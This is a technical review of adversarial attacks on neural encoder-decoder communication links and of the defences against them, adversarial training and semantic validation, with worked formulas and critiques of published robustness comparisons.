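# Adversarial training and semantic validation as defences for learned communication systems: cost and effectiveness

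## Learned encoders and decoders and the attacks they face

In a learned communication system, the sender encodes and the receiver decodes with neural networks that are trained together. In a conventional radio link, engineers design separate algorithms to compress the source, add redundancy against errors and turn the bits into a waveform, and the receiver undoes these steps in reverse order. A learned link replaces most of these stages with two networks, an encoder that turns the source (a message number, an image or a sentence) into numbers for transmission and a decoder that turns the received numbers into an output. Designers call communication semantic when they judge the result by whether meaning or task performance survives, rather than whether every bit does.

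A small, deliberately chosen disturbance can completely change a neural network's output, even when random noise of the same size would have no effect. An attacker may therefore be able to make the decoder in a learned link output a wrong message without overpowering the signal.

### One message through the link

The encoder f maps a source s to a vector x̃, the latent representation. A radio has limited transmit power, so a fixed step then rescales the vector. For K numbers and an average power P, Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, use

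x = √(KP) · x̃ / ‖x̃‖,

where ‖x̃‖ is the length of the vector. After this step every transmission carries the same energy. The encoder cannot drown out the noise with larger numbers; it can only place different sources at points that are hard to confuse.

The channel delivers

y = hx + n,

where n is random noise and h is fading, the random gain of the radio path (h = 1 in the simplest model). The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, in decibels: 0 dB means equal power and 10 dB means ten times more signal than noise. A receiver that knows h can divide by it, as Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, do before decoding. That leaves x + n/h, so a deep fade amplifies the noise. The decoder g then maps the received vector to an output ŝ. In some systems this output is the end product. Others pass it to a further network, a task classifier,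 which might name the object in a reconstructed image.

Training runs many sources through the whole chain, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output departs from the wanted one) and adjusts the weights of both networks to lower it. These adjustments are calculated backwards from the output, through the channel and into the encoder, so the channel model has to be differentiable. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find which small change to the input raises the loss most. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one such change, and projected gradient descent (PGD) makes several, repeating the calculation before each.

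### Four kinds of system and their scores

The smallest system sends one of M messages. In *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, O'Shea and Hoydis (2017) built it as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, here after a pass through a noisy channel. The input is a list of M numbers, with a one at the position of the chosen message and zeros elsewhere. The decoder returns M probabilities that sum to one, and the receiver picks the message with the highest. The performance measure is the block error rate, the probability that the decoded message ŝ differs from the sent message s. With sixteen messages (four bits) over seven uses of the channel, the whole network has 791 adjustable parameters, and it matched the block error rate of the classical Hamming (7,4) code under maximum-likelihood decoding. The design scales poorly because the input and output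 lists grow with the number of messages, and at eight bits it already has 135,944 parameters. The small size is useful for studying attacks, since a researcher can test a disturbance on every message.

Joint source-channel coding for images encodes pixel values directly instead of choosing from a list of messages. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues trained one convolutional network to map pixel values to channel symbols and another to map them back, with no compressed file or bits in between. The output is designed to be an approximation, and training reduces the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between sent and reconstructed pixels. The usual quality measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE) decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value; a structural similarity index follows perceived quality more closely. The advantage of the learned link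 is that its quality falls gradually as the channel worsens, whereas a digital link holds its quality until the noise exceeds what its code can correct, and then loses the picture completely. The drawback is that the learned decoder never fails in a way that could raise an alarm.

*Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication Systems* (Xie, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepSC, the reference design for text, which is built on the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A semantic encoder represents each word in its context, and a channel encoder compresses that representation for sending. In the version that Slim and colleagues attack, a sentence fills 40 positions. The semantic encoder produces 128 numbers for each position, and the channel encoder reduces them to 16. The receiver expands the 16 numbers back to 128 and computes a score for every word of the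 vocabulary at every position. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is large when the decoder gives the true word a low probability.

Researchers usually score the recovered text with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Multiple Access in the Era of Distributed Computing and Edge Intelligence* (2024) describes how BLEU compares word sequences in the sent and recovered sentences. BLEU-1 compares only single words. BLEU cannot also serve as the training loss because, according to *Semantic Communications* (2022), the gradient then vanishes. It is also only a rough measure of meaning. If a link turns "the train leaves at nine" into "the train leaves at five", BLEU-1 is 0.8 because four of the five words survive, even though the departure time is wrong. A faithful paraphrase can score lower. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed sentence similarity, which compares whole sentences.

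When agents such as robots, vehicles or simulated players learn to send each other messages, there is no correct output to check a message against. Each agent's network turns its observations into a vector, which the other agents' networks use as an input when they choose an action. The vector may travel by radio or over an ordinary network that delivers it exactly. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the networks together to raise a reward, and performance is measured by that reward or by the rate of success at the task. In the survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that such training ties the meaning of a transmission to the design of the reward.

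### Where a disturbance can enter

Every attack discussed here has a perturbation budget, the largest disturbance the attacker may add. Researchers limit either the change to each coordinate, written ε, or the power of the disturbance. Without a limit, it would be pointless to ask whether a system resists attack, because an attacker who can replace the whole signal can make the receiver output anything.

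The source is the easiest part of the system for an attacker to reach. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small deceptive object placed in front of a surveillance camera. The attacker needs neither a radio nor access to a device, and the encoder transmits the altered image like any other.

An attacker inside the sender can alter an internal representation. Slim and colleagues suggest this could happen through another tenant on the edge computer that hosts the encoder, or through tampered firmware between two stages. An outsider could use published weights to compute the disturbance in advance, but someone would still have to inject it. The damage depends heavily on which stage is disturbed. At ε = 0.3 and 9 dB, without fading (h = 1), an undefended DeepSC trained on European Parliament proceedings fell to a BLEU-1 of about 0.10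 when they disturbed the output of the semantic encoder. It kept about 0.71 when they disturbed the word embeddings (the vectors that first stand for each word), and about 0.96 when they disturbed the 16 numbers per position that leave the channel encoder. This last stage is narrow, so the attacker has fewer coordinates to change, and the loss is least sensitive to changes there. Without fading, a disturbance added after the power normalisation is arithmetically the same as one added over the air. The 0.96 therefore weakly suggests that a radio attack on DeepSC needs a larger budget than an attack inside the sender. Slim and colleagues used a coarse version of PGD in which every step jumps to the edge of the budget, and a finer search might do more damage.

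On the radio channel the attacker transmits a signal p of their own. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, write the received vector as

y = x + n + p

and give the attacker two possible goals. One is to find the shortest p that makes the decoder misread a particular message. The other is to fix a power limit and find the p that raises the block error rate most. A jammer also transmits on the victim's frequency, but sends noise without any preferred direction, whereas p points where the decoder is weakest. That precision is fragile. Timing and frequency offsets misalign p with the samples it should hit, and a wrong estimate of the radio path changes its strength and phase on arrival. Ho and colleagues accordingly treat results that assume perfect alignment as a benchmark, and do not claim that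 a practical attacker would have it.

Attackers can also exploit the messages between agents. An attacker who controls one agent, or the link from it, can send the others a false vector, and a captured agent need not keep the change small. The damage can spread because the recipients act on the message, and their actions change what every agent observes and sends next. Zhang and colleagues warn that such failures may appear only at the level of the whole group and resemble ordinary coordination noise. They infer this from how the systems work and do not measure how often it happens.

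All of these attacks target a trained system. Poisoned training data and hidden triggers are a separate threat with its own defences.

### The multi-domain attack of 2022

Sagduyu and colleagues showed early on that an attacker can combine entry points. They sent MNIST handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, over a simulated noisy channel. The decoder reconstructed the image and a task classifier identified the digit. The loss for the encoder and decoder was the MSE plus a penalty, with weight 0.2, for any classifier loss above a threshold. The researchers retrained the link and the classifier in turn over several rounds, so that the classifier learned from images that had crossed the channel. Without an attack, the reconstruction error was 0.019 at 5 dB and 40 channel uses.

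To attack the source, Sagduyu and colleagues computed the gradient through the entire chain, including the classifier, and added one FGSM step to the image. At a strength of 0.3, accuracy fell to 0.11, roughly what guessing among ten digits would give, while the MSE was 0.09. They call that distortion small and conclude that the attack threatens the meaning more than the picture. The gap is less striking than it sounds, because an MSE of 0.09 is nearly five times the clean error and a person would probably notice it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.3 in every pixel is enough to produce a mean squared change of 0.09. An undefended digit classifier is also vulnerable to such images without a radio link, so this half of the study provides little information about the link.

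The attack on the channel is more directly relevant. The researchers computed the gradient through only the decoder and classifier, added the resulting disturbance to the received signal, and measured its power relative to the receiver's noise. The disturbance cut accuracy sharply even when this ratio was low. Gaussian noise, which a conventional jammer sends, had to be much stronger than the receiver's noise to have a comparable effect. When the researchers also disturbed the image, at the mild strength of 0.1, the attacker needed less radio power for a given loss of accuracy, because the image disturbance survived transmission and added to the one in the received signal. Targeted attacks, which steer the classifier towards a particular wrong digit, succeeded less often than attacks designed to cause any error.

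The study tested small, undefended networks against an attacker who knew all of them. It established that the system is vulnerable under these conditions, but not how vulnerable it is to an attacker with less knowledge.

### What the attacker has to know

The usual labels for attackers describe different things, so several can apply to the same attacker. White-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the model. An input-agnostic attacker uses a perturbation that does not depend on the message, and an adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind.

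A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, so it can compute gradients exactly. For an attack over the air, Ho and colleagues also assume that the attacker is synchronised with the transmitter, which depends more on equipment and timing than on knowledge. Few real attackers would have all this, but researchers assume it to study the decoder's weakness separately from the attacker's practical difficulties.

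A black-box attacker lacks the model's weights, but papers differ on what else the attacker knows or can do, so two black-box results may assume quite different powers. Ho and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the number of bits sent, the number of channel uses and the channel model, but cannot query the target. The attacker uses this information to train substitute autoencoders, designs a disturbance against several of them at once, and relies on it transferring to the unknown target. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anyone who interacts with the system only through its inputs and outputs, which can include repeated queries. They reserve "grey-box" for attackers who see some internal signals, such as confidence scores.

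Even with every weight in hand, a radio attacker has a further problem: a disturbance fitted to one message requires knowing that message by the time it is on the air. An input-agnostic attacker avoids this by looking for a single p that works across all messages:

maximise Pr[g(x + n + p) ≠ s] over p, subject to ‖p‖² ≤ P_max.

Ho and colleagues call such a p universal because the attacker sends the same p with every message, though it need not cause an error every time. Their search keeps a population of candidate disturbances, recombines and mutates them, rescales any that exceed the power limit, and ranks them by the share of the M messages that the decoder gets wrong. A perturbation generator is a network trained to produce disturbances that work without knowledge of the message. It can produce many different ones, so the receiver has no fixed pattern to subtract.

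An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. An attacker with white-box access may have every weight of a system and still not adapt, running an attack written for an undefended system that fails for reasons an adaptive attacker would have addressed. Adapting to a retrained decoder means computing gradients on the new weights. Adapting to a check on the output means learning or guessing its rules, then searching for wrong outputs that satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues note that defences which detect or transform suspicious inputs are often brittle once attackers optimise against them.

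### Why encryption and error correction do not settle the matter

Encryption hides a message, authentication reveals tampering, and error-correcting codes repair damage. Zhang and colleagues consider all three necessary but insufficient in a semantic link. How far this holds depends on where the attack enters.

Encryption and signing do not help when the disturbance enters at the source, or inside the sender before these steps. The sender encrypts and signs a representation that is already corrupt, the receiver confirms that it arrived intact, and the decoder turns it into the wrong output.

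Signals sent over the air are hard to validate. The image system has no bits between encoder and decoder for a checksum to cover, and noise alters the numbers in every transmission, so a test for an exact match would reject every transmission. Any vector within the power and bandwidth limits is a permitted signal, and the decoder produces an output for each one. In the small autoencoder, the M probabilities sum to one whether or not y lies near anything the encoder could have sent. No second code follows the decoder to catch its mistakes, because the decoder itself performs the error correction. These problems would exist even if learned links were no more fragile than classical codes.

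Designers could instead convert the latent representation to bits and protect those with an ordinary code and an authentication tag. That would stop most covert tampering over the air, but the link would lose the gradual degradation that made it attractive. Zhang and colleagues write that crafted interference can distort the meaning while leaving bit error rates and checksums largely unaffected. This can happen if the decoder works from the received waveform, but not if it receives only verified bits, since identical bits produce identical output. Some researchers have built encryption into joint source-channel coding, and *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes several such designs. They are meant mainly to keep eavesdroppers from reconstructing the source, rather than to keep the decoder's output correct.

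### The two defences

Adversarial training changes the networks before deployment. At each step the designer computes disturbances that raise the model's loss, adds them to the training data, and adjusts the weights so that the output stays correct. Formally, the weights θ should minimise the average of

max L(θ, input + δ, correct output) over all δ within the budget,

so the system learns from the worst disturbance the budget allows. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, and FGSM or PGD stands in for it. Slim and colleagues, for instance, give the loss on clean inputs and the loss on disturbed ones equal weight. The designer has to settle in advance where the disturbance enters, how large it may be and which attack generates it. The deployed system runs as before, with different weights.

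Semantic validation tests the networks' output without changing the networks. The designer specifies constraints that any correct output must satisfy. For example, a decoded command must be one the machine accepts, or a vehicle's reported position must be reachable from its last one. The validator then accepts the output, repairs it, or rejects it and perhaps requests that it be sent again. This requires no assumption about where the disturbance entered or how large it was, but it does require constraints that separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Constraints that are too strict cause false rejection, the refusal of a correct output, while constraints that are too loose let wrong messages pass. A grammar check accepts both "the train at five" and "the train at nine", and only a validator that has the timetable can detect the wrong one.

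## How much robustness training with channel noise already gives

Designers normally train a learned link on random noise, so any further defence has to improve on what that training already provides. *A Survey on Robust Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* (Hong, Park and Kim, 2026) describes the simulated channel as a layer without trainable weights between the encoder and the decoder. As in the autoencoder of O'Shea and Hoydis, a noise layer adds a new random vector each time a message passes through. Over many passes, the decoder receives a cloud of vectors for each message and learns to decode the whole cloud correctly, while the encoder learns to keep the clouds of different messages apart.

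Even against random noise, this protection depends on the training conditions. Hong and colleagues report that a link trained for one channel can degrade severely on another. Training on a mixture of channels helps only partly, and usually gives worse results than training for the channel in use. Two studies appear to contradict each other on crafted disturbances.

### A four-bit autoencoder and a Hamming code

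Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked the small sixteen-message autoencoder with a disturbance that does not depend on the message sent. Each round of their algorithm draws a random message and random noise. If the decoder still recovers the message, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to the disturbance that causes an error, then scales the total back if it exceeds the power limit. After ten rounds, even a weak disturbance raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude and did more harm than Gaussian noise of the same power.

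The comparison with a classical link used a weaker attacker, who kept the disturbances that still caused errors after a random time shift and extracted their main common direction. The attacker then used this direction against a second autoencoder, a convolutional one whose weights were unknown to the attacker. The classical link sent each bit as a plus or minus sign, using the Hamming (7,4) code and maximum-likelihood decoding. The disturbance had a quarter of the signal's power (−6 dB). The autoencoder made more errors under this attack than under jamming, whereas the classical link's error rate was about the same under both.

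The classical link also did better under Gaussian jamming, although autoencoders of this kind roughly match it when there is no attack. This is surprising because Gaussian jamming only adds more of the noise the autoencoder was trained on. A decoder fitted to one noise level may work less well at another.

### Images over a learned link and a classical one

*Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared a convolutional joint source-channel coding system with a classical link of the same bandwidth and power, sending small colour images over both. The classical link compressed each image with the BPG image format and protected the bits with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, in which each parity check covers only a few bits and the decoder passes estimates between bits and checks until every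 check holds. The attacker knew the whole system, saw the received signal and fitted the disturbance to it. The paper measured the power the attacker needed to reduce the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio to 15 dB, or an MSE of about 0.03.

Against the learned link, the attack followed the gradient of the distortion in small steps until it reached the target. The classical link has no such gradient, so the researchers scored each bit's vulnerability in advance by how many other bits it reaches through shared checks, how many short loops it lies on in the code, and how weakly the checks constrain it. The attack then pushed the received symbols towards the point where their bits become ambiguous, giving ten times the usual weight to the most vulnerable bits.

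At an SNR of 12 dB, this attack broke a classical link in which five of every six bits carried data at a power of 0.0075. The learned link withstood the gradient attack up to a power of 0.11, more than 14 times as much. The study also reports a factor of 16 at 10 dB, but for a different task, in which a device sends measurements of the radio channel back to a base station.

### A lower bound on the attacker's power

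Zhang, Shao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect robustness. It uses the decoder's Lipschitz constant G, which limits how steep the decoder can be: if the received vector moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most G·d. Let ρ = ‖p‖² be the power of the disturbance p, and let D0 and D1 be the squared distances between source and output without and with the attack. The output starts at a distance √D0 from the source, and the attack moves it by at most G√ρ. Hence

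√D1 ≤ √D0 + G√ρ, and so ρ ≥ (√D1 − √D0)² / G²,

as long as the attack does not reduce the distortion.

If D0 = 0.01 and D1 = 0.09, the attacker has to move the output from a distance of 0.1 to 0.3, a shift of at least 0.2. With G = 2, the disturbance must be at least 0.1 long, so its power must be at least 0.01. Halving G to 1 doubles the minimum length to 0.2 and quadruples the minimum power to 0.04.

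The study's longer derivation uses a first-order approximation of the decoder near the received vector r, g(r + p) ≈ g(r) + Jp, where the matrix J holds the decoder's slopes at r. This is accurate only for small disturbances. The argument above gives the same bound without the approximation, provided G holds everywhere. The approximation matters if G is estimated only from the slopes at r, because a larger disturbance may carry the signal into a steeper region where less power is enough.

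The same approximation explains why noisy training should make the decoder smoother. With noise of variance σ² in each received number, the average distortion is roughly

D0 ≈ (error without noise) + σ² · (sum of squared slopes),

where the slopes are the singular values of J, the factors by which the decoder stretches a movement in different directions. Training that lowers D0 therefore flattens the decoder, and stronger noise gives flatness more weight. Hong and colleagues describe a method for classifiers that adds a similar penalty explicitly and scales it with the noise variance.

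Lowering this sum usually lowers G but does not guarantee a small G. Training penalises the slopes in all directions together, averaged over the signals the encoder sends, whereas G depends on the steepest slope anywhere. The image link has 768 channel uses, so random noise puts on average 1/768 of its energy into any one direction, while an attacker can put all of the attack's energy there. A single steep direction may therefore add little to the training loss and still be very useful to an attacker. Zhang, Shao and colleagues also leave out the error without noise when they rewrite the bound in terms of σ and G, so that version can be too optimistic whenever compression alone causes noticeable distortion.

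Their theoretical comparison of the two systems has a more serious problem. It uses the lower bound for the learned link and an upper bound for the classical one, derived from Shannon's limits on communication over a noisy channel. Those limits also apply to joint coding, so the upper bound holds for the learned link too. A valid lower bound for the learned link cannot exceed that upper bound, so the theory cannot show that either system is more robust. The claim rests on the experiments, which measure attack power rather than G.

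### How far the two studies disagree

| | Sadeghi and Larsson | Zhang, Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content of one transmission | One of 16 messages | An image of 3,072 values, or a channel report of 1,024 |
| Channel uses | 7 | 768, or 256 for the report |
| Classical link | Hamming (7,4), maximum-likelihood decoding | Compression followed by an LDPC code |
| Attacker's knowledge in the comparison | Not the target's weights, the message or the timing | The whole system and the received signal |
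| Attack on the classical link | A disturbance computed on an autoencoder | An attack designed for LDPC codes |
| Measure | Block error rate at a fixed attack power | Attack power for a fixed distortion |

Sadeghi and Larsson never attacked the classical link with a disturbance designed for its Hamming code, and a simple calculation suggests that one would have done much more damage. The closest codewords differ in three of seven signs, so moving a noiseless signal halfway from one to the other takes 3/7, or 43 per cent, of its energy. A disturbance with 25 per cent of the signal's energy cannot cause an error without noise, but aimed at the nearest codeword it moves the signal about three quarters of the way to that halfway point. The classical link's equal performance under both attacks therefore shows only that the disturbance they used missed the code's weak directions.

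The distortion target in the 2026 experiments favours the learned link. Once the LDPC decoder fails, the compressed image collapses, so the attacker needs the same power for a modest loss of quality as for a severe one. The learned link degrades gradually, so a modest loss takes less power. If its clean MSE is 0.0025, the lower bound on attack power is about six times smaller for a target MSE of 0.01 (20 dB) than for 0.03 (15 dB). If the real attack power fell in the same proportion, the learned link's lead would shrink from a factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.

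The bound also does not apply directly to the autoencoder's block error rate. A receiver that picks one of sixteen messages switches abruptly from one to another, so its robustness depends on how far the received signal is from the point where the choice changes. An attacker can therefore need more power to cause a given distortion in the learned image link, even though the small autoencoder is easily made to misread its messages.

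Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, made a narrower comparison of neural and conventional decoders on the same classical codes. They trained the neural decoders on noise levels from 2 to 8 dB. On a 49-bit LDPC code at 6 dB, one neural decoder got about one codeword in 50,000 wrong without an attack and one in 26 wrong under a PGD attack. On a longer code, a conventional decoder's error rate rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000, but it was again tested only against a disturbance computed on a neural decoder.

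The gap between random and crafted disturbances in this study is clear, but the exact size of the disturbances is uncertain. Lei and colleagues describe it as a thousandth of the signal energy, which at 6 dB would raise the noise by about half a per cent. Yet a random disturbance of the same nominal size multiplied the errors on the 49-bit code by five, which is hard to explain if it was that small.

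### Why the measured power is an upper estimate

The figures of 0.11 and 0.0075 are upper bounds on the minimum power a successful attack needs, because a better attack might need less. The true ratio could therefore be larger or smaller than 14. Zhang, Shao and colleagues compared their gradient attack on the learned link with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which weighs the size of a disturbance against its effect, and found that the latter needed more power. But their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack stopped as soon as it reached the target, without trying to shrink the disturbance further, so the comparison is weak evidence that 0.11 is close to the minimum.

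*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) shows how misleading a weak attack can be as a test of robustness. It studies neural networks that estimate each bit from a received 5G signal, before a conventional LDPC decoder corrects the errors. A standard PGD attack, with gradients computed back through ten rounds of LDPC decoding, did no better than Gaussian noise. The receiver looked robust, but the attack had failed because the gradient almost vanished on its way back through the decoder. When the decoder is confident, its update function is nearly flat, and each round shrinks the gradient by a factor of ten to a hundred until it reaches the limits of numerical precision.

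Saini and colleagues then computed the attack from the bit estimates that enter the LDPC decoder. On the larger of two receivers, over channels the attacker had not seen, this attack made half of the blocks fail at −10 dB relative to the signal. Gaussian noise needed −1.5 dB, and the standard attack followed almost the same curve. Testing with only the standard attack would therefore have overestimated the power an attacker needs by a factor of about seven. Correcting an error of that size for the learned system would remove most of its lead in the image experiment. The lower bound does not depend on finding a good attack, but it is useful only with a trustworthy value of G, which would have to come from a formal proof.

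### Pixel error and meaning

An image can have a low MSE and still lose its meaning. If an attacker brightens a 4-by-4-pixel patch of a 32-by-32 image by half the full range, the MSE is 0.004, which is a PSNR of 24 dB. That is far from the 15 dB target, but the patch could cover the number on a speed sign. An attacker who wants to cause a particular misreading may therefore need much less power than one who has to degrade the whole image.

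For this reason, Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, measured both pixel quality and the accuracy of an image classifier. They also attacked the source image. Channel noise provides no training against this attack because it enters only after the encoder. Without added defences, their link remained vulnerable to PGD attacks on the image even at high SNR. Their defences, which include training on crafted disturbances, raised classification accuracy under this attack by up to about 38 percentage points.

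## How adversarial training of an encoder and decoder works

Random channel noise rarely contains the disturbances that would harm a decoder most, so adversarial training searches for them. The method comes from image classification and needs some changes for a link with limited power and a random channel.

### The objective and one training step

Written out with the channel included, the designer's objective is

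min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; s, h, n, δ) ].

L is the loss for source s when the channel has gain h and noise n and the attacker adds δ. E is the average over sources and channel draws, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any coordinate. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied this objective for image classifiers, without a channel. The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the training. If the worst loss within the budget is small, no allowed disturbance can do much harm, but a low training loss shows only that the search used in training failed to find a damaging disturbance.

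One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of sources and a channel realisation (gain and noise) for each. Slim and colleagues use 128 sentences at a time and an SNR between 5 and 10 dB.
2. Run the link without an attack and compute the clean loss.
3. Hold the weights fixed and search for a δ within the budget that raises the loss.
4. Run the link with δ added and compute the adversarial loss.
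5. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The next step needs a new search, because a disturbance that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

The last step holds δ fixed, although changing the weights also changes the attacker's best choice of δ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. At a maximum, a tiny shift in δ brings the attacker no gain, so the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope with δ fixed at the value that maximises the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, which real networks and searches do not provide, so it makes the procedure plausible but does not prove that it works.

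### The fast gradient sign method

Let v be the vector under attack, which could be an image, a set of word embeddings or a received signal. It has d coordinates, and the loss has the gradient a = (a₁, …, a_d) with respect to them. For a small disturbance,

L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + a₁δ₁ + … + a_dδ_d.

The budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose each one on its own: +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every coordinate then adds ε|aᵢ|, and the loss rises by

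ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|) = ε‖a‖₁.

Under this approximation, no disturbance within the budget raises the loss more than δ = ε·sign(a). The sum of absolute values, ‖a‖₁, is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this way of choosing δ as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

In DeepSC, the semantic encoder produces 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers for a sentence. If the gradient has magnitude 0.001 in each of them and ε is 0.3, FGSM raises the loss by 0.3 × 0.001 × 5,120 = 1.54. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the 5,120 contributions of ±0.0003 mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0003 × √5,120 = 0.021. The worst case is therefore √5,120, or about 72, times the typical random effect, although both disturbances have the same energy. About half of the random disturbances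 lower the loss. For the 640 numbers that leave the channel encoder, the same calculation gives a factor of 25. The factor is smaller when the gradients are unequal, and falls to 1 if only one coordinate affects the loss.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits fits this calculation. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM images. Training on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2 per cent, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9 per cent. The test used the same attack as the training, so it does not show how well the network would resist a different one. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4 per cent, so a receiver could not reliably have detected them by looking for low-confidence outputs.

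The first-order formula can also indicate where a link is weakest before anyone runs an attack. Slim and colleagues computed ε‖a‖₁ on undisturbed sentences at three stages of DeepSC. The values ranked the stages in the same order as the damage from actual attacks, with the output of the semantic encoder first, though this test covered only one design. The formula may also be less accurate along the direction an attacker would use than along random ones, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers depart from straight-line behaviour more often along the FGSM direction.

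### Projected gradient descent

PGD's smaller, repeated steps can follow the curvature:

δ ← Π( δ + α·sign(∇L(v + δ)) ).

The step size is α, and the projection Π returns δ to the permitted set. If each coordinate of δ must stay between −ε and ε, projection clips any coordinate outside that range. For example, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a coordinate at 0.25 with a positive gradient moves to 0.35 and is clipped to 0.3. A coordinate can also reverse direction if its gradient changes sign between steps, which cannot happen in FGSM because it takes only one step. If the search starts from zero, the number of steps times α must be at least ε for a coordinate to reach the limit.

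The best evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum comes from Mądry and colleagues. For each of five images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at widely separated disturbances, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will find much worse disturbances. A network trained against PGD correctly classified 46 per cent of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training against PGD required larger networks than ordinary training, because the boundary between classes has to lie some distance from every training image.

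These results do not necessarily apply to communication systems. For example, training Saini and colleagues' 5G receivers with standard PGD would use disturbances hardly more effective than noise, because the gradient almost vanishes in the LDPC decoder.

### What a communication link changes

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that a network can reduce the effect of disturbances at a hidden layer by making the numbers in that layer very large. For example, if one layer multiplies its output by ten and the next divides by ten, the clean result stays the same, but a disturbance of 0.3 added in between has only a tenth of its former effect. Power normalisation prevents this on the radio channel, but it can still happen inside the sender. A gain in robustness measured there at a fixed ε may therefore partly reflect larger numbers, which a designer can check by comparing the layer's average magnitude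 before and after training.

The normalisation also cancels any disturbance that only changes the length of the latent representation. A search that starts before this step therefore has to calculate its gradient through the normalisation, or it wastes part of the budget on changes that never reach the channel.

Nan and colleagues give time-varying channels as one reason why methods from computer vision do not transfer directly. In *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image link against over-the-air attacks. The gradient of the loss depends on the channel's current gain and noise. Suppose that in one coordinate the gradient is 1 for one channel draw and −3 for another. An attacker who wants to raise the loss but has seen only the first draw adds +ε, which lowers the average loss over the two draws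 by ε. If the attacker averages the gradients first, the result is −1, so the attacker adds −ε and raises the average loss by ε.

How much averaging the search needs depends on what the attacker knows. The training objective above takes the maximum separately for each draw, which matches the attacker in the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who sees the received signal. An attacker who has to commit in advance needs one disturbance for all draws, and

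max over δ of E[L] ≤ E[ max over δ of L ].

Training on a separate disturbance for each draw therefore prepares the link for a stronger attacker, but it may reduce performance when there is no attack by more than the real threat justifies. The same inequality applies to an attacker who does not know the message. Nan and colleagues train on this weaker kind of attack, using a perturbation generator whose only input is random numbers.

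Slim and colleagues redraw the channel at every step of their search. Because each PGD step reaches the edge of the budget, the final disturbance follows the sign of the last gradient alone, and the search does not average over channel draws. This may be one reason why adversarial training helped less with fading. Training at the output of the semantic encoder improved BLEU under the matching attack by 0.537 without fading but only 0.155 with it. Deep fades are another likely reason, because they damage a link whether or not it has a defence.

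If two messages produce signals a distance D apart, a disturbance of length D/2 can move either signal to the midpoint, where no decoder can tell them apart. Training only the decoder can improve the boundaries between messages but cannot overcome this limit. Training the encoder as well can move vulnerable messages further apart without increasing the power. The encoder receives a useful gradient even when the disturbance enters after it, because the attack starts from the encoder's output. However, both ends of the link then need the new weights. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey of satellite and airborne links, describes another arrangement, in which a module at the transmitter generates adversarial examples and a module at the receiver learns to remove them together with the channel noise.

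A limit on each coordinate of the disturbance (the ℓ∞ norm) suits images because it keeps every pixel close to its original value. A radio attacker has limited power, which corresponds to a limit on the disturbance's length (the ℓ2 norm). If that limit is ε, the best first-order choice of disturbance is δ = ε·a/‖a‖₂, where a is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and the loss rises by ε‖a‖₂ to first order.

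The same numerical limit can allow very different attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In the DeepSC example, a disturbance with an ℓ2 length of 0.3 raises the loss by only 0.021, whereas changing every coordinate by 0.3 raises it by 1.54. Slim and colleagues used 0.3 for both limits. If their ℓ2 limit applies to a whole sentence, the ℓ2-trained model was trained on disturbances 72 times shorter than those used for the FGSM-trained model. The ℓ2-trained model still performed well at moderate ℓ∞ budgets, though it sometimes deteriorated under stronger attacks.

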